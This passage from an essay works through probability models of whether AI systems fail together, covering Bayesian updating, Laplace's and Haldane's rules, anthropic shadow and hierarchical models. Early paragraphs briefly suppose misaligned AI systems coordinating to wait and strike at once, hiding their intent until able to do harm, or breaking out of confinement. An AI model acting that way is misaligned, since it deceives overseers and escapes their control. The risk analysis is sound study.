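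Hubinger and the critic also disagreed about whether people would correct failures in time. The critic argued that if people can learn from the first failures, later systems need not have the same faults. Hubinger answered that many organizations keep copying methods that have known safety problems. He added that misaligned systems with similar goals might coordinate and wait until they could all act at once, giving people no warning. The critic doubted that misaligned systems would have the same goals, and noted that humans are very similar to one another and still fail to cooperate. If the systems did coordinate, the trials would affect each other as well as depend on a shared unknown.

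Copying and the difficulty of alignment are separate reasons to expect joint failure. Building a system from scratch avoids the faults of a copied one but doesn't make alignment easier. Developers who deploy copies of one system succeed or fail together even if alignment is easy. In the running example, if all five developers deploy the same system and its copies always behave alike, they all fail with probability 0.20, compared with 0.0655 if each builds its own. The probability that none fails also rises, from 0.619 to 0.80.

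## What one safe attempt or year says about the next

When systems tend to succeed or fail together, the outcome of one trial is evidence about the next. In the running example, one failure raises the risk that the next trial fails from 20% to 65%. A safe trial lowers that risk to 8.75%, because it makes the hard world less likely.

### Updating after each trial

The rule for learning from outcomes described earlier, which multiplies credences and rescales them, is called Bayes' rule. A safe trial has probability 0.95 in the easy world and 0.20 in the hard one, so credences of 0.8 and 0.2 become 0.76 and 0.04. Dividing both by their sum, 0.80, gives 0.95 and 0.05. The predictive probability, which is the probability of the next outcome given the outcomes so far, is then

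0.95 × 0.05 + 0.05 × 0.80 = 0.0475 + 0.04 = 0.0875.

Repeating the calculation gives the other rows of the table.

| Record so far | Credence in the hard world | Probability that the next trial fails |
|---|---|---|
| No trials | 0.20 | 20% |
| One failure | 0.80 | 65% |
| One safe trial | 0.05 | 8.75% |
| Two safe trials | 0.011 | 5.8% |
| Three safe trials | 0.0023 | 5.2% |
| One failure and two safe trials, in any order | 0.15 | 16.3% |

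Each failure multiplies the odds of the hard world against the easy one by 16 (0.80/0.05), and each safe trial divides them by 4.75 (0.95/0.20), so it takes two safe trials to outweigh one failure. However long the safe record, the predicted probability that the next trial fails never falls below 5%, because trials fail 5% of the time even in the easy world.

Before a trial, the average of the possible new forecasts, weighted by their probabilities, equals the current forecast. Here, the first trial has a 0.80 probability of lowering the forecast from 20% to 8.75% and a 0.20 probability of raising it to 65%, and 0.80 × 0.0875 + 0.20 × 0.65 = 0.20. The average stays at 20% because the rise, though less likely, would be larger than the fall.

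After a single trial, the probability that the next one fails depends only on the outcome, the mean failure rate p and the pairwise correlation ρ. If the first trial was safe, this probability is p(1 − ρ), which is 0.20 × 0.4375 = 0.0875 in the running example. If it failed, the probability is p + (1 − p)ρ, or 0.65.

### Laplace's rule of succession

The calculation is even shorter if a beta distribution describes the unknown rate. The credence in a rate θ is then proportional to θ^(α−1) × (1 − θ)^(β−1), and its mean is α/(α + β). Each safe trial multiplies the credence in θ by 1 − θ, which adds 1 to β and leaves α unchanged. After n safe trials, the probability that the next one fails is therefore

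α / (α + β + n).

A failure adds 1 to α instead. The two parameters thus act like counts of imaginary failures and safe trials from before the real trials start. It takes α + β safe trials to halve the original risk.

If every rate is equally credible, α and β are both 1 and the formula becomes 1/(n + 2). This is Pierre-Simon Laplace's rule of succession. He used it to calculate the odds that the sun will rise tomorrow, given that it had risen every day for 5,000 years, and got about 1.8 million to one in favour. Zabell (1989) points out that the rule doesn't require an infinite sequence. Suppose an urn holds a fixed number of marbles, each red or white, and every possible number of red ones, from none to all, is equally probable. If n marbles drawn without replacement are all white, the next is red with probability 1/(n + 2), however many marbles the urn held.

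Under Laplace's rule, after n safe trials, the probability that the next k are also safe is (n + 1)/(n + k + 1). This goes to zero as k grows, so under this rule no safe record, however long, gives any credence to the system never failing. *J. B. S. Haldane's Rule of Succession* (Wagenmakers, 2023) discusses a fix that Haldane proposed in 1932. His formula follows if we put half of the credence on a failure rate of exactly zero and spread the other half evenly over all rates. After n safe trials, the credence that failure is impossible is then (n + 1)/(n + 2), and the next trial fails with probability 1/(n + 2)².

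The table compares four forecasters who have seen only safe trials. The beta distribution in the third column has the same mean and correlation as the running example (α is about 0.156 and β about 0.622).

| Safe trials so far | Easy and hard worlds | Beta distribution | Laplace's rule | Haldane's rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% | 50% | 25% |
| 1 | 8.75% | 8.75% | 33% | 11% |
| 3 | 5.2% | 4.1% | 20% | 4% |
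| 10 | 5.0% | 1.4% | 8.3% | 0.7% |
| 100 | 5.0% | 0.15% | 1.0% | 0.01% |

The two forecasters in the second and third columns agree about the first trial and the effect of one outcome. After a hundred safe trials, their forecasts differ by a factor of more than 30, because the first regards 5% as the lowest possible rate and the other gives some credence to rates near zero.

Several writers object to Laplace's assumption that every rate is equally credible. *Rethinking Laplace's Rule of Succession* notes that it gives a rate below 0.0001 the same credence as a rate between 0.3456 and 0.3457, although many processes succeed only in rare edge cases. Arbital's *Laplace's Rule of Succession* argues that even in Laplace's time, the hypotheses that the sun always rises and that it never rises deserved extra credence. According to *Limitations of Laplace's rule of succession*, the rule usually overestimates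 the chance of events that have never happened, because it gives them a 50% chance of happening in the first period.

The usual solution is to choose the probability of the first trial directly, from comparable cases or common sense. Epoch AI's *Grokking semi-informative priors* explains how Tom Davidson did this in a 2021 forecast of when someone will build artificial general intelligence, a system with roughly the full range of human intellectual abilities. Each calendar year is a trial, with a constant but unknown probability that someone succeeds. For example, if the first year has a probability of 1% and α is 1, then β is 99. After 50 years without success, the probability for the next year is 1/150, or about 0.7%. This is only a third lower than the starting probability, whereas Laplace's rule would have lowered it from 50% to about 2%.

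With years, unlike coin tosses, someone also has to choose the length of a trial, and the choice changes the result of Laplace's rule. Before any evidence, the rule gives a failure in the first year a probability of 1/2 if each trial is a year and 12/13 if each trial is a month. *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule* (Sevilla and Erdil, 2022) proposes a correction that doesn't depend on the unit. After n years without a failure, it gives a failure within the next m years a probability of m/(m + n), so after ten safe years the probability of a failure in the next ten is 1/2.

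### Risks that compound and risks that do not

David Krueger, a machine-learning and AI safety researcher, once overlooked this kind of updating. He claimed that if running an AI system he called SketchyBot for a month has a 5% chance of destroying the world, then running it for five years has a chance of 1 − 0.95^60, or about 95%. He later realized that this is a mistake if the 5% reflects uncertainty about what kind of system SketchyBot is.

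Suppose we have 5% credence that SketchyBot will destroy the world on its first day and 95% credence that it is completely safe. Running it for a day, a month or five years then carries the same 5% risk. If people are still alive after the first day, they can conclude that it is safe. The mixing distribution puts the failure rate at either 1 or 0, so the correlation between any two months is 1. Calculating a 95% risk over five years from a 5% monthly risk instead assumes a known rate and no correlation.

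Krueger thought a safe first day would be some evidence about a real advanced system, but not strong evidence, because the system might behave well until it could do harm. He concluded that people might get lucky and find that fairly naive approaches to alignment work, but that nobody should count on this. He still gave a lot of weight to models in which AI systems are not dangerous at first but have a roughly constant chance of becoming dangerous in each second they run, for instance by breaking out of their confinement or having a critical insight.

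Readers of his argument replied that the distinction between epistemic and aleatory risk was not quite the right one. The calculation 1 − 0.95^60 assumes that failures in different months are independent, which may or may not hold for either kind of risk. For example, if training gave an AI system good or bad values at random, with a 5% chance of bad ones, the risk would be aleatory but wouldn't compound, because the random event happens only once. Running more copies of the finished system wouldn't add to the risk either, because they would all have the same values.

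Epistemic risk, which comes from not knowing a settled fact, can also compound. One reader imagined a perfectly aligned system that goes wrong on 1% of possible questions, with nobody knowing which ones. Whether a particular question is dangerous is already settled, but different questions are roughly independent, so a user who asks a hundred of them has a 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%, chance of asking at least one dangerous question. Ignorance about separate questions averages out, as it does with undetected faulty parts in separate pieces of equipment, but ignorance about a single fact that affects every month does not.

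An engineer who keeps software services running described a risk between these extremes. Most failures come right after someone switches on new hardware or deploys new code, so nearly all of a 5% risk might be over within a short time.

A real system could have both a possible flaw from the start and a continuing risk. Suppose we have 4% credence that SketchyBot has a flaw that will destroy the world in the first month, and that otherwise it has an independent 1% chance of doing so each month. The risk in the first month is 0.04 + 0.96 × 0.01 = 0.0496, almost the same as before. The probability of surviving all 60 months is 0.96 × 0.99^60, or about 0.525.

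| Model | Risk in month 1 | Risk in month 2, if month 1 is safe | Risk over 60 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known risk of 5% every month | 5% | 5% | 95% |
| 5% credence that it is unsafe from the start | 5% | 0% | 5% |
| 4% credence in a flaw, otherwise 1% every month | 5% | 1% | 47% |
| Constant monthly risk of 1% (credence 0.9) or 41% (credence 0.1) | 5% | 3.5% | 51% |

All four models give about the same risk for the first month, so a person's estimate of that risk doesn't show which model they believe. The right precautions depend on the model. In the third model, a test that reliably found the flaw before launch would remove about four fifths of the first month's risk but would lower the five-year risk only from 47% to 45%. Removing the continuing 1% risk would lower the five-year risk to 4%.

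One reader suggested replacing the risk per second with the probability that a system ever becomes dangerous during its use, since people have better intuitions about the total. Krueger thought the rate still mattered because many systems might become dangerous only after a very long time, in which case people could run them for limited periods or use the time to prepare.

### A constant risk with a falling average

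In the last row of the table, the risk falls from 5% to 3.5% after one safe month, although the system itself hasn't changed. The probability of failure in the next period, given none so far, is the hazard. If every possible hazard is constant but nobody knows which one is real, the average hazard can only fall as safe periods accumulate, since safe periods shift credence towards the lower values. In each period the drop is

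Var(θ) / (1 − E(θ)),

where the mean and variance use the latest credences. In the running example the first drop is 0.09 / 0.80 = 0.1125, which takes the hazard from 0.20 to 0.0875. The drops end when the variance reaches zero, at which point the person knows the rate.

The same effect occurs in physical equipment. *Theoretical Explanation of Observed Decreasing Failure Rate* (Proschan, 2000, a reprint of a 1963 paper) reports a study of the times between failures of the air-conditioning systems in a fleet of jet aircraft. In the pooled data, the failure rate seemed to decrease with time since the last failure, as if the systems improved with use. Closer analysis showed that each aircraft had a constant failure rate, but that the rates differed between aircraft. The long intervals without a failure came mostly from the aircraft with low rates.

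An airline that looked only at the pooled data might have run every new system on the ground for a few weeks to improve it. This would have helped the airline find the bad systems but would not have improved any of them. Proschan could tell whether systems improved with use or differed from one another because the fleet had many aircraft and each had repeated failures. We have only one world in which to observe the difficulty of alignment, and a run of safe years would look the same whether the risk had been low all along or people had been reducing it. The hazard also won't stay constant from year to year if AI systems become more capable.

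If the years do share one hazard, a forecaster who ignores the fall in the average hazard after each safe year will overestimate the long-term risk. If each trial in the running example is a year, the probability of ten safe years is 0.8 × 0.95^10 + 0.2 × 0.20^10, or 0.48, but compounding 20% a year would give 0.8^10, or 0.11.

The economist Martin Weitzman applied the same mathematics to money in *Why the Far-Distant Future Should Be Discounted at Its Lowest Possible Rate* (1998). He asked how much a benefit centuries away, such as a milder climate, is worth today if nobody knows what interest rates will be. At an interest rate r, a dollar paid in t years is worth e^(−rt) dollars now, which is the discount factor. Weitzman showed that we should average the discount factors across the possible scenarios, not the interest rates. If rates of 1% and 7% are equally likely, a dollar in a hundred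 years is worth 0.368 dollars in one case and 0.001 in the other, for an average of 0.184. Discounting at the average rate of 4% would give 0.018, a tenth as much.

In Weitzman's proof, the weight of a scenario with rate r in the average, relative to that of the scenario with the lowest rate, shrinks in proportion to e^(−(r − r_min)t), so eventually only the lowest rate matters. In the running example, each safe year divides the odds of the hard world against the easy one by 4.75, and the hazard approaches 5%.

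Averaging over possible interest rates has been controversial, but averaging over possible levels of risk should be less so. The economist Christian Gollier pointed out that if we average an investment's future values instead of its present values, the effective rate rises towards the highest possible one. There is no such choice for survival, because by the rules of probability, the chance of surviving t years is the average of the survival probabilities in the possible worlds.

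The chance of surviving for a very long time therefore depends almost entirely on the safest worlds a person finds credible. In the running example, the probability of a hundred safe years is about 0.5%. If the person moves 1% of their credence to a world where failure is impossible, that probability roughly triples, to 1.5%, while the risk in the first year barely changes.

### When failure ends the record

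A catastrophe that killed everyone would leave nobody to record it, so anyone who looks back will find an unbroken run of years without one, however dangerous the world is. Suppose that every failure in the running example is fatal and that someone is alive after three years. If the three safe years are evidence, the person's credence in the hard world has fallen to 0.0023 and the risk in the fourth year is 5.2%. But the person might reason that any living observer would see three safe years, in the easy world or the hard one, so they have learned nothing. Their credence would then stay at 0.2 and the risk at 20%.

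Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, defend a version of the pessimistic answer. They imagine a huge volcanic eruption that has a 50% chance of happening in a given million years, and that humanity has a 10% chance of surviving. People are alive afterwards if no eruption happened (probability 0.5) or if one happened and humanity survived (probability 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05). Among survivors, the share with an eruption in their past is 0.05/0.55, or 1 in 11. The actual probability of an eruption is 5.5 times as high, and Ćirković and colleagues infer that survivors who rely on their own history will underestimate the danger by that factor. The factor grows without limit as the chance of survival goes to zero. They conclude that the historical record is no basis for estimating the probability of an event that is sure to kill everyone.

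Ćirković and colleagues apply this to particle accelerators. In 1983 Piet Hut and Martin Rees considered the fear that a collider could trigger a collapse of the vacuum, which would destroy the Earth and everything near it. They replied that cosmic rays had been hitting the Earth and the Moon at higher energies for about 4.5 billion years without triggering one. Ćirković and colleagues find no comfort in this record, because observers could not exist on a planet where a collapse had happened. They accept evidence that doesn't depend on our own survival. For instance, astronomers can estimate the risk of a collision with a black hole from what they know about the stars in our part of the galaxy.

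The philosopher Teruji Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, disagrees. On the standard Bayesian view, what a person should believe depends on the evidence they have, and it doesn't matter in itself that they could not have had different evidence. Thomas considers someone who fishes with a net that has six-inch holes and catches only fish longer than that. Usually her catch is weak evidence about whether the pond contains smaller fish. But if she knows that somebody designed the net to catch every fish in the pond, the wide holes are evidence that there are no small ones. She couldn't have caught a small fish in either case, yet she should draw different conclusions. Similarly, a researcher who seeks out centenarians on a Mediterranean diet learns little about the diet from their having reached 100. A researcher who had picked the same people at random in their youth would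 learn a lot.

To decide which case human survival resembles, Thomas introduces two observers. Jack is the latest of many generations of Earthlings, each of which faced the risk of a fatal eruption. Jill studies the Earth's history from Mars, which has no such risk. She could have discovered that life on Earth had ended, so for her the long survival of Earthlings is plainly evidence that fatal eruptions are rare, just as a long run of tails is evidence that a coin seldom lands heads. Jack and Jill can know all the same facts about the Earth and about each other. The only difference is that Jack knows he is Jack and Jill knows she is Jill. Thomas sees no reason why this should affect the estimated rate of eruptions, so Jack should agree with Jill.

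Thomas also explains the factor of 5.5. If Jack already knew that the chance of an eruption was one half per period, and that none had been fatal, he should expect eruptions in only 1 of every 11 past periods, which is 5.5 times fewer. But if he doesn't know the chance and finds 1 eruption in 11 periods, it doesn't follow that he should estimate the chance at one half. Ćirković and colleagues consider the evidence from the eruption record but leave out the evidence from survival, which Thomas calls a form of base-rate neglect.

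Comparing two possible chances of an eruption per period, 1/2 and 1/11, shows how the two pieces of evidence combine. Suppose Jack looks back on 11 periods with one eruption, and each eruption leaves survivors with probability 0.1.

| Evidence | Probability if the chance is 1/2 | Probability if the chance is 1/11 | Evidence favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fatal eruption in 11 periods | 0.0014 | 0.39 | 1/11, by 281 to 1 |
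| Exactly one eruption, given that none was fatal | 0.39 | 0.099 | 1/2, by 3.9 to 1 |
| Both together | 0.00054 | 0.039 | 1/11, by 72 to 1 |

The second row is the effect that Ćirković and colleagues describe. It favours the higher chance, but the first row outweighs it. The final odds of 72 to 1 are the same as those from tossing a coin 11 times and seeing one head. The deadliness of eruptions does not affect these odds, because the probability that a single known eruption left survivors is 0.1 under either hypothesis.

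Thomas finds the same omission in two other studies. In 2019, Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall estimated the natural risk of human extinction from the roughly 200,000 years our species has existed. Surviving that long is a million times more likely if the annual risk is one in 100 million than if it is 7 in 100,000. They worried that the record would be uninformative if a species takes about that long to produce anyone able to examine it. Thomas answers that, in that case, humanity's surviving long enough to produce such observers is itself evidence of a low extinction rate. In 2005, Max Tegmark and Bostrom had tried to avoid the problem by using the date the Earth formed. They concluded with 95% confidence that vacuum decay and similar disasters happen in any one region less than once in 2.5 billion years on average. By Thomas's calculation, counting the whole age of the universe as evidence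 would raise this limit to 4.5 billion years.

Thomas's argument relies on the principle that a person who knows the chance of an event should give it that credence. Thomas expects readers to dispute when the principle applies. Some philosophers would apply it in an imagined state where a person doesn't yet know which of all the people who ever live they are. Learning "I am Jill" would then count in favour of worlds with fewer people, because Jill is a larger share of a smaller population. Fatal eruptions reduce the number of people, so Jill's credence in them would be higher than the known chance. Thomas thinks it would be unfortunate if ordinary reasoning about coins depended on how many people each outcome would bring into existence, and prefers to apply the principle to people who know who they are.

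If Thomas is right, survivors of fatal risks can use the predictive probabilities above unchanged, but some of them will be badly wrong. Someone in the hard world has a 0.8% chance of surviving three trials, and a survivor there would estimate the risk of the next trial at 5.2% when it is actually 80%. Only 0.23% of those who would survive three trials are in the hard world. The dispute does not arise for failures that leave people alive to study them, such as those in laboratory tests of AI systems, because observers in both worlds can see them happen.

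## Models with separate levels for developers, attempts and years

In the updating calculations so far, one safe trial lowered the forecast for every other trial by the same amount, as exchangeability requires. Few people would accept this for real developers, because a company's safe deployment would normally raise our confidence in its own next deployment more than in a rival's. Statisticians handle such cases by assuming exchangeability within groups of similar trials and giving each group its own failure rate.

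### Exchangeability within groups

De Finetti introduced this weaker condition, partial exchangeability, in 1938. Fortini and Petrone (2024), in *Exchangeability, prediction and predictive modeling in Bayesian statistics*, retell his example of two coins. If the coins look exactly alike, a person may judge all the tosses of both to be exchangeable. If the coins are completely different, the person may learn nothing about one from tosses of the other. De Finetti was most interested in coins that look almost alike, where tosses of one coin affect the forecast for the other, but less than the other coin's own tosses do. The two groups of tosses could also come from one coin tossed by two people, or at different temperatures.

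Trials are partially exchangeable if their joint probability stays the same whenever we reorder the trials inside a group, without moving any trial to another group. Suppose there are M groups, each with an endless sequence of trials, and that group j has had s_j failures in n_j trials. De Finetti's theorem then becomes

P(outcomes) = ∫ θ₁^s₁ (1−θ₁)^(n₁−s₁) × … × θ_M^s_M (1−θ_M)^(n_M−s_M) dF(θ₁, …, θ_M).

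Each group has its own rate, and the mixing distribution F is now a joint distribution over all the groups' rates. With two coins, F puts all its weight on equal rates if the coins look exactly alike, makes the rates independent if the coins are completely different, and gives more weight to similar rates if the coins look almost alike.

The earlier example of careful and careless developers fits this form. F puts weight 0.8 on the pair of failure rates 4% (careful) and 6% (careless), and weight 0.2 on the pair 70% and 90%. If a careful developer fails, credence in the hard world rises to 0.81. The forecast for another careful developer rises from 17% to 58%, and the forecast for a careless one from 23% to 74%.

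An analyst still has to decide which groups to use. Lindley and Novick (1981), in *The Role of Exchangeability in Inference*, describe inference as passing from a sample to a new individual and use exchangeability to connect the two. The difficulty is choosing the appropriate probability for the new individual. They discuss Simpson's paradox, in which merging groups reverses a comparison. The invented record below covers 200 AI systems, some of which had an outside safety audit.

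| | High-risk systems that failed | Low-risk systems that failed | All systems that failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audited | 16 of 80 (20%) | 1 of 20 (5%) | 17 of 100 (17%) |
| Not audited | 6 of 20 (30%) | 8 of 80 (10%) | 14 of 100 (14%) |

Audited systems failed less often than unaudited ones in both risk classes but more often overall, because companies mostly audited high-risk systems. If we know only that a company chose to audit its next system, we should forecast a 17% chance of failure. If we also know that the system is high-risk, we should forecast 20%. If a regulator audits systems picked at random, half of them will be high-risk, and we should expect 12.5% to fail, compared with 20% if none were audited.

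The last forecast needs a stronger assumption than the other two. Saarela, Stephens and Moodie (2020), in *The role of exchangeability in causal inference*, explain that exchangeability within groups is enough to predict the outcome for one more member of a group. To predict what a treatment would do, we must also judge that the treated and untreated cases were exchangeable before the treatment. Random assignment guarantees this. Without it, an analyst must use prior knowledge to choose which features to include. Companies that pay for audits may be more careful in ways the table leaves out, so requiring audits of the others might help less than the table suggests.

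### Deriving the levels

Dividing trials into ever finer groups eventually leaves too few in each group to learn from. A hierarchical model solves this by treating the groups themselves as exchangeable.

Suppose an analyst has a list of developers and knows nothing that distinguishes them. Each developer's attempts are exchangeable with one another, so the theorem gives developer j its own rate θ_j. The developers are also exchangeable, because swapping two whole records would not change the analyst's probabilities. Each rate is the long-run fraction of failures in a record, so swapping the records swaps the rates, and the rates θ₁, θ₂, … form an exchangeable sequence too. If the list of developers could go on for ever, the Hewitt–Savage version of the theorem applies to this sequence. The rates are then like independent draws from one distribution G, which the analyst does not know:

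P(outcomes) = ∫ [∫ θ^s₁ (1−θ)^(n₁−s₁) dG(θ)] × … × [∫ θ^s_M (1−θ)^(n_M−s_M) dG(θ)] dμ(G).

Each inner integral averages over one developer's possible rates. The outer integral averages over possible distributions G, weighted by the mixing distribution μ. Nguyen and Wei (2026), in *Optimal transport based theory for latent structured models*, call a hierarchical model a mixture of mixtures. All developers share the unknown G, which might centre on 5% in the easy world and on 80% in the hard world.

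Exchangeable groups can differ as much as we like, since G can spread its weight from 1% to 99%. Exchangeability fails only if we know something about which group is which. Some statisticians have still found the assumption unrealistic. The blog post *Understanding exchangeability in statistical modeling* (2022) describes a 1972 discussion in which Oscar Kempthorne objected that schools were known to differ widely. Where he had records on particular schools, the remedy was to add them to the model.

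G is hard to estimate from outcomes. If each developer makes a single attempt, the probability of the outcomes depends only on the mean of G. If 200 of a thousand developers fail, all of them could have had a 20% chance of failure, or 200 could have been certain to fail and the rest certain to succeed. With two attempts each, the two cases can be told apart, because about 4% of developers would fail twice in the first case and 20% in the second. Even a large sample may not be enough to determine the shape of a mixing distribution. When each observation equals a hidden quantity plus normally distributed noise, Nguyen and Wei report that the smallest error any method can guarantee in estimating the distribution of the hidden quantity shrinks only as 1/√(log n). At that rate, halving the error obtained with a thousand observations would take a trillion observations.

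### Pulling a developer's estimate toward the group's

Suppose long experience has shown that developers' failure rates follow a beta distribution with α = 2 and β = 8, which has a mean of 20%. If a developer fails 3 times in 5 attempts, its observed failure rate is 60%, but the updating rule for beta distributions gives an estimate of (2 + 3)/(10 + 5), or 33%. This estimate is a weighted average of the developer's observed rate and the group mean, with a weight of n/(n + α + β) on the observed rate after n attempts.

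| Record | Developer's own rate | Weight on own record | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 failures in 5 | 0% | 0.33 | 13% |
| 3 failures in 5 | 60% | 0.33 | 33% |
| 30 failures in 50 | 60% | 0.83 | 53% |

The pull is stronger when developers differ little compared with the uncertainty in each record. If α were 20 and β were 80, the mean would still be 20%, but developers would be much more alike, and 3 failures in 5 attempts would raise the estimate only to 22%. If α were 0.2 and β were 0.8, the same record would raise it to 53%.

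In practice the analyst does not know the group's distribution either, so one developer's record also changes the estimates for the others. Suppose each developer's failure rate is drawn from a beta distribution with α = 1 and β = 19 in the easy world (mean 5%) and with α = 8 and β = 2 in the hard world (mean 80%), with the usual credences of 0.8 in the easy world and 0.2 in the hard one. If one developer fails at its first attempt, the probability that its next attempt fails rises from 20% to 67%, and the probability that a developer that has never tried will fail at its first attempt rises from 20% to 65%. The two probabilities are close because the failure is mostly evidence about which world we are in.

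Fortini and Petrone show that a forecast for one group based on every group's record is on average at least as accurate as a forecast based on only that group's record. The benefit disappears as that group's record grows.

### Hierarchical models of AI tests

Researchers who test AI systems have begun to fit such models because test results fall into groups. *Statistical Uncertainty Quantification for Aggregate Performance Metrics in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2025) compares two language models on three tasks. The first task has few questions, and one model answers 100 correctly while the other answers 115. Both answer 5,000 correctly on the second task and 10,000 on the third. A hierarchical model with beta distributions reduces the extra noise caused by the first task's small number of questions.

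*Knowing When to Stop* (2026) uses separate levels to reduce testing. A tester puts each question to a model several times, so answers are grouped by question, and questions by the pairing of one model with one task. The tester stops repeating a question once the model's answers to it are consistent, and stops testing a pairing once its overall performance is clear enough. More answers to the same question give little information about the other questions, just as more attempts by one developer give little information about how developers differ.

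Hierarchical models can also be checked against models without pooling. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports a trial in which novices attempted five laboratory tasks, some using language models and others only the internet. The researchers fitted statistical models that treated the tasks separately and others that partially pooled them, with and without a term for each participant's skill. They compared how well each model predicted outcomes left out of the fitting, and chose the one with partial pooling and a skill term.

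*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) illustrates why pooling matters, though it is not clearly a hierarchical analysis. It re-examines METR's data on 26 AI systems. METR is an organisation that estimates the length of task, measured in human working time, that each system can complete. The paper compares new statistical models with a baseline on tasks left out of the fitting. For most individual systems, the results were too uncertain to show whether the new models or the baseline did better. The evidence built up only when the researchers pooled all 26 systems.

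Harm from AI systems is much harder to model this way because the record is so short. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) found too little data on realized risks to check their models, so they asked experts for estimates instead. They note that biological weapons are an exception, because the lack of attacks in recent years sets an upper bound on the risk. Nobody could estimate how much failure rates vary among developers from a record with no catastrophes, so the variances in the next example are invented.

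### A world term, a developer term, a year term and an attempt term

When several influences act on a failure rate, it is convenient to add them up on the log-odds scale. The log-odds of a probability p are ln(p/(1−p)), which is 0 for 50%, −2.9 for 5% and 1.4 for 80%. Any sum of terms on this scale converts back to a probability between 0 and 1. For attempt k by developer i in year t, let

log-odds of failure = m + W + D_i + Y_t + E_itk.

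Here m is a known average, and the other terms are independent and normally distributed around zero. The world term W, with a variance of 2, covers factors shared by every attempt, such as the difficulty of alignment. The developer term D_i, with a variance of 1, covers lasting differences between developers, such as a careful culture. The year term Y_t, with a variance of 0.5, affects all developers in one year, for example through a faulty testing tool that they all use. The attempt term E_itk, with a variance of 0.5, affects only one attempt.

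The log-odds of one attempt have a total variance of 2 + 1 + 0.5 + 0.5 = 4. The correlation between the log-odds of two attempts is the variance of the terms they share, divided by 4. The last column gives an example in which every attempt has expected log-odds of −3, which is a failure rate of 4.7%. If one attempt turns out to have log-odds of −1, or 27%, the median failure rate of a second attempt rises from 4.7% to the value shown.

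| Second attempt | Shared terms | Shared variance | Correlation | Median failure rate rises to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same developer, same year | W, D, Y | 3.5 | 0.875 | 22% |
| Same developer, different year | W, D | 3 | 0.75 | 18% |
| Different developer, same year | W, Y | 2.5 | 0.625 | 15% |
| Different developer, different year | W | 2 | 0.5 | 12% |

Outcomes (failure or success) are less strongly correlated than the log-odds, because each outcome is still random once the rate is fixed. If m is 0, the four correlations between outcomes are about 0.34, 0.29, 0.24 and 0.19, and they are even lower when failures are rare. The figure of 0.875 is therefore too high to use in the earlier formulas for counting failures.

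More developers and more years average out every term except W. If five developers each make one attempt a year for ten years, the average of the fifty attempts' log-odds has a variance of 2 + 1/5 + 0.5/10 + 0.5/50 = 2.26. This variance can never fall below 2, the variance of W. We could eventually estimate the other variances by comparing developers and years, but we have only one world from which to estimate the variance of W.

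### Tables of developers by years

The log-odds model assumes bell curves and terms that add up. Around 1980, David Aldous and Douglas Hoover independently worked out what follows from symmetry alone. An endless table could have a row for each developer, a column for each year, and a 1 in every cell where that developer failed that year. Such a table is separately exchangeable if reordering the rows, the columns or both doesn't change its probability. *Bayesian Models of Graphs, Arrays and Other Exchangeable Random Structures* (Orbanz and Roy, 2013) gives the example of users who rate films, where the order of the users or the films doesn't matter.

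The Aldous–Hoover theorem states that a table is separately exchangeable exactly when it has the same probabilities as one built by the rule

X_it = H(U, A_i, B_t, C_it),

where H is a fixed function and U, the A's, the B's and the C's are independent random numbers between 0 and 1. A_i belongs to the developer's row, B_t to the year's column and C_it to the single cell, while U is the same for the whole table. For yes-or-no outcomes, U selects a function w, developer i fails in year t with probability w(A_i, B_t), and C_it serves as the coin toss that decides the outcome.

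The shared unknown is U or, equivalently, the function w that it selects. Two cells in different rows and different columns have only U in common, so they are independent once U is known. The shared unknown here is a rule that gives a rate to every combination of developer and year, whereas in de Finetti's theorem it is a single rate.

For example, suppose half of all developers are careful and half are careless, and half of all years are calm and half are rushed by competition, but nobody knows which are which. U determines which of two sets of rates applies.

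| | Easy world, calm year | Easy world, rushed year | Hard world, calm year | Hard world, rushed year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful developer | 2% | 4% | 70% | 80% |
| Careless developer | 4% | 10% | 80% | 90% |

As in the running example, the rates average 5% in the easy world and 80% in the hard one, so two different developers in two different years both fail with probability 0.13. The probability that one developer fails in two different years is 0.131, which is barely higher because the worlds differ much more than the developers do.

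Aldous and Hoover's theorem also allows influences that are not additive. In the easy world, a rushed year raises a careful developer's log-odds by 0.71 and a careless developer's by 0.98, so no single year term could describe both. Their work also covers tables whose rows and columns list the same things, such as a record of which developer copied a method from which. In such a table, we can only reorder the rows and columns together.

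The theorem requires an infinite table, but real developers and years are finite in number, and a finite table with the same symmetry may not extend to an infinite one. In *Finite row-column exchangeable arrays*, Bassan and Scarsini (1998) derive conditions that a finite table's correlations must satisfy for it to extend.

The order of the years also matters. Orbanz and Roy write that the crucial question in modelling data over time is which parts of the model to treat as exchangeable. One option is to group the years by what happened in the year before. If developers become cautious after a failure, years that follow a failure can form one exchangeable group, and years that follow a safe year another. Persi Diaconis and David Freedman proved that beliefs of roughly this kind amount to a mixture of Markov chains, provided the process keeps returning to its starting state. In a Markov chain,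 the probabilities for next year depend only on what happened this year. Another option is to include in the model whatever makes the years different, which for AI is mainly the rising capability of the systems.

### Rising capability as a known feature

Fortini and Petrone use an example from medicine to show how to include a known feature. If several hospitals give patients the same treatment, an analyst may judge the hospitals exchangeable. If the hospitals give different doses, the analyst should expect similar results where the doses are close. Results at 10 milligrams then help a lot in predicting results at 11 milligrams, and perhaps little in predicting results at 100.

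Let c be the capability of an AI system, measured on a scale where today's systems are at 0, and suppose that

log-odds of failure = −4 + βc,

where β is either 0 or 2 and both values are equally credible. The shared unknown is now the slope β, which says how fast the risk grows with capability. At c = 0, the log-odds are −4 whatever β is, and every system fails 1.8% of the time. At c = 3, the failure rate is still 1.8% if β is 0, but it is 88% if β is 2.

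Trials at c = 0 cannot distinguish the two values, because every outcome there is equally probable under both. After a million such trials, the two values would still be equally credible, and the forecast for a system at c = 3 would still be 45%, the average of 1.8% and 88%.

An analyst who ignored capability and treated all the trials as exchangeable would instead lower the forecast for every later trial, including those at c = 3, to 1.4% after ten safe trials at c = 0. This figure uses the beta distribution that matched the running example in the last section.

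Trials at intermediate levels help distinguish β = 2 from β = 0. The last column shows how many safe trials in a row are needed to cut the odds of β = 2 against β = 0 by a factor of ten.

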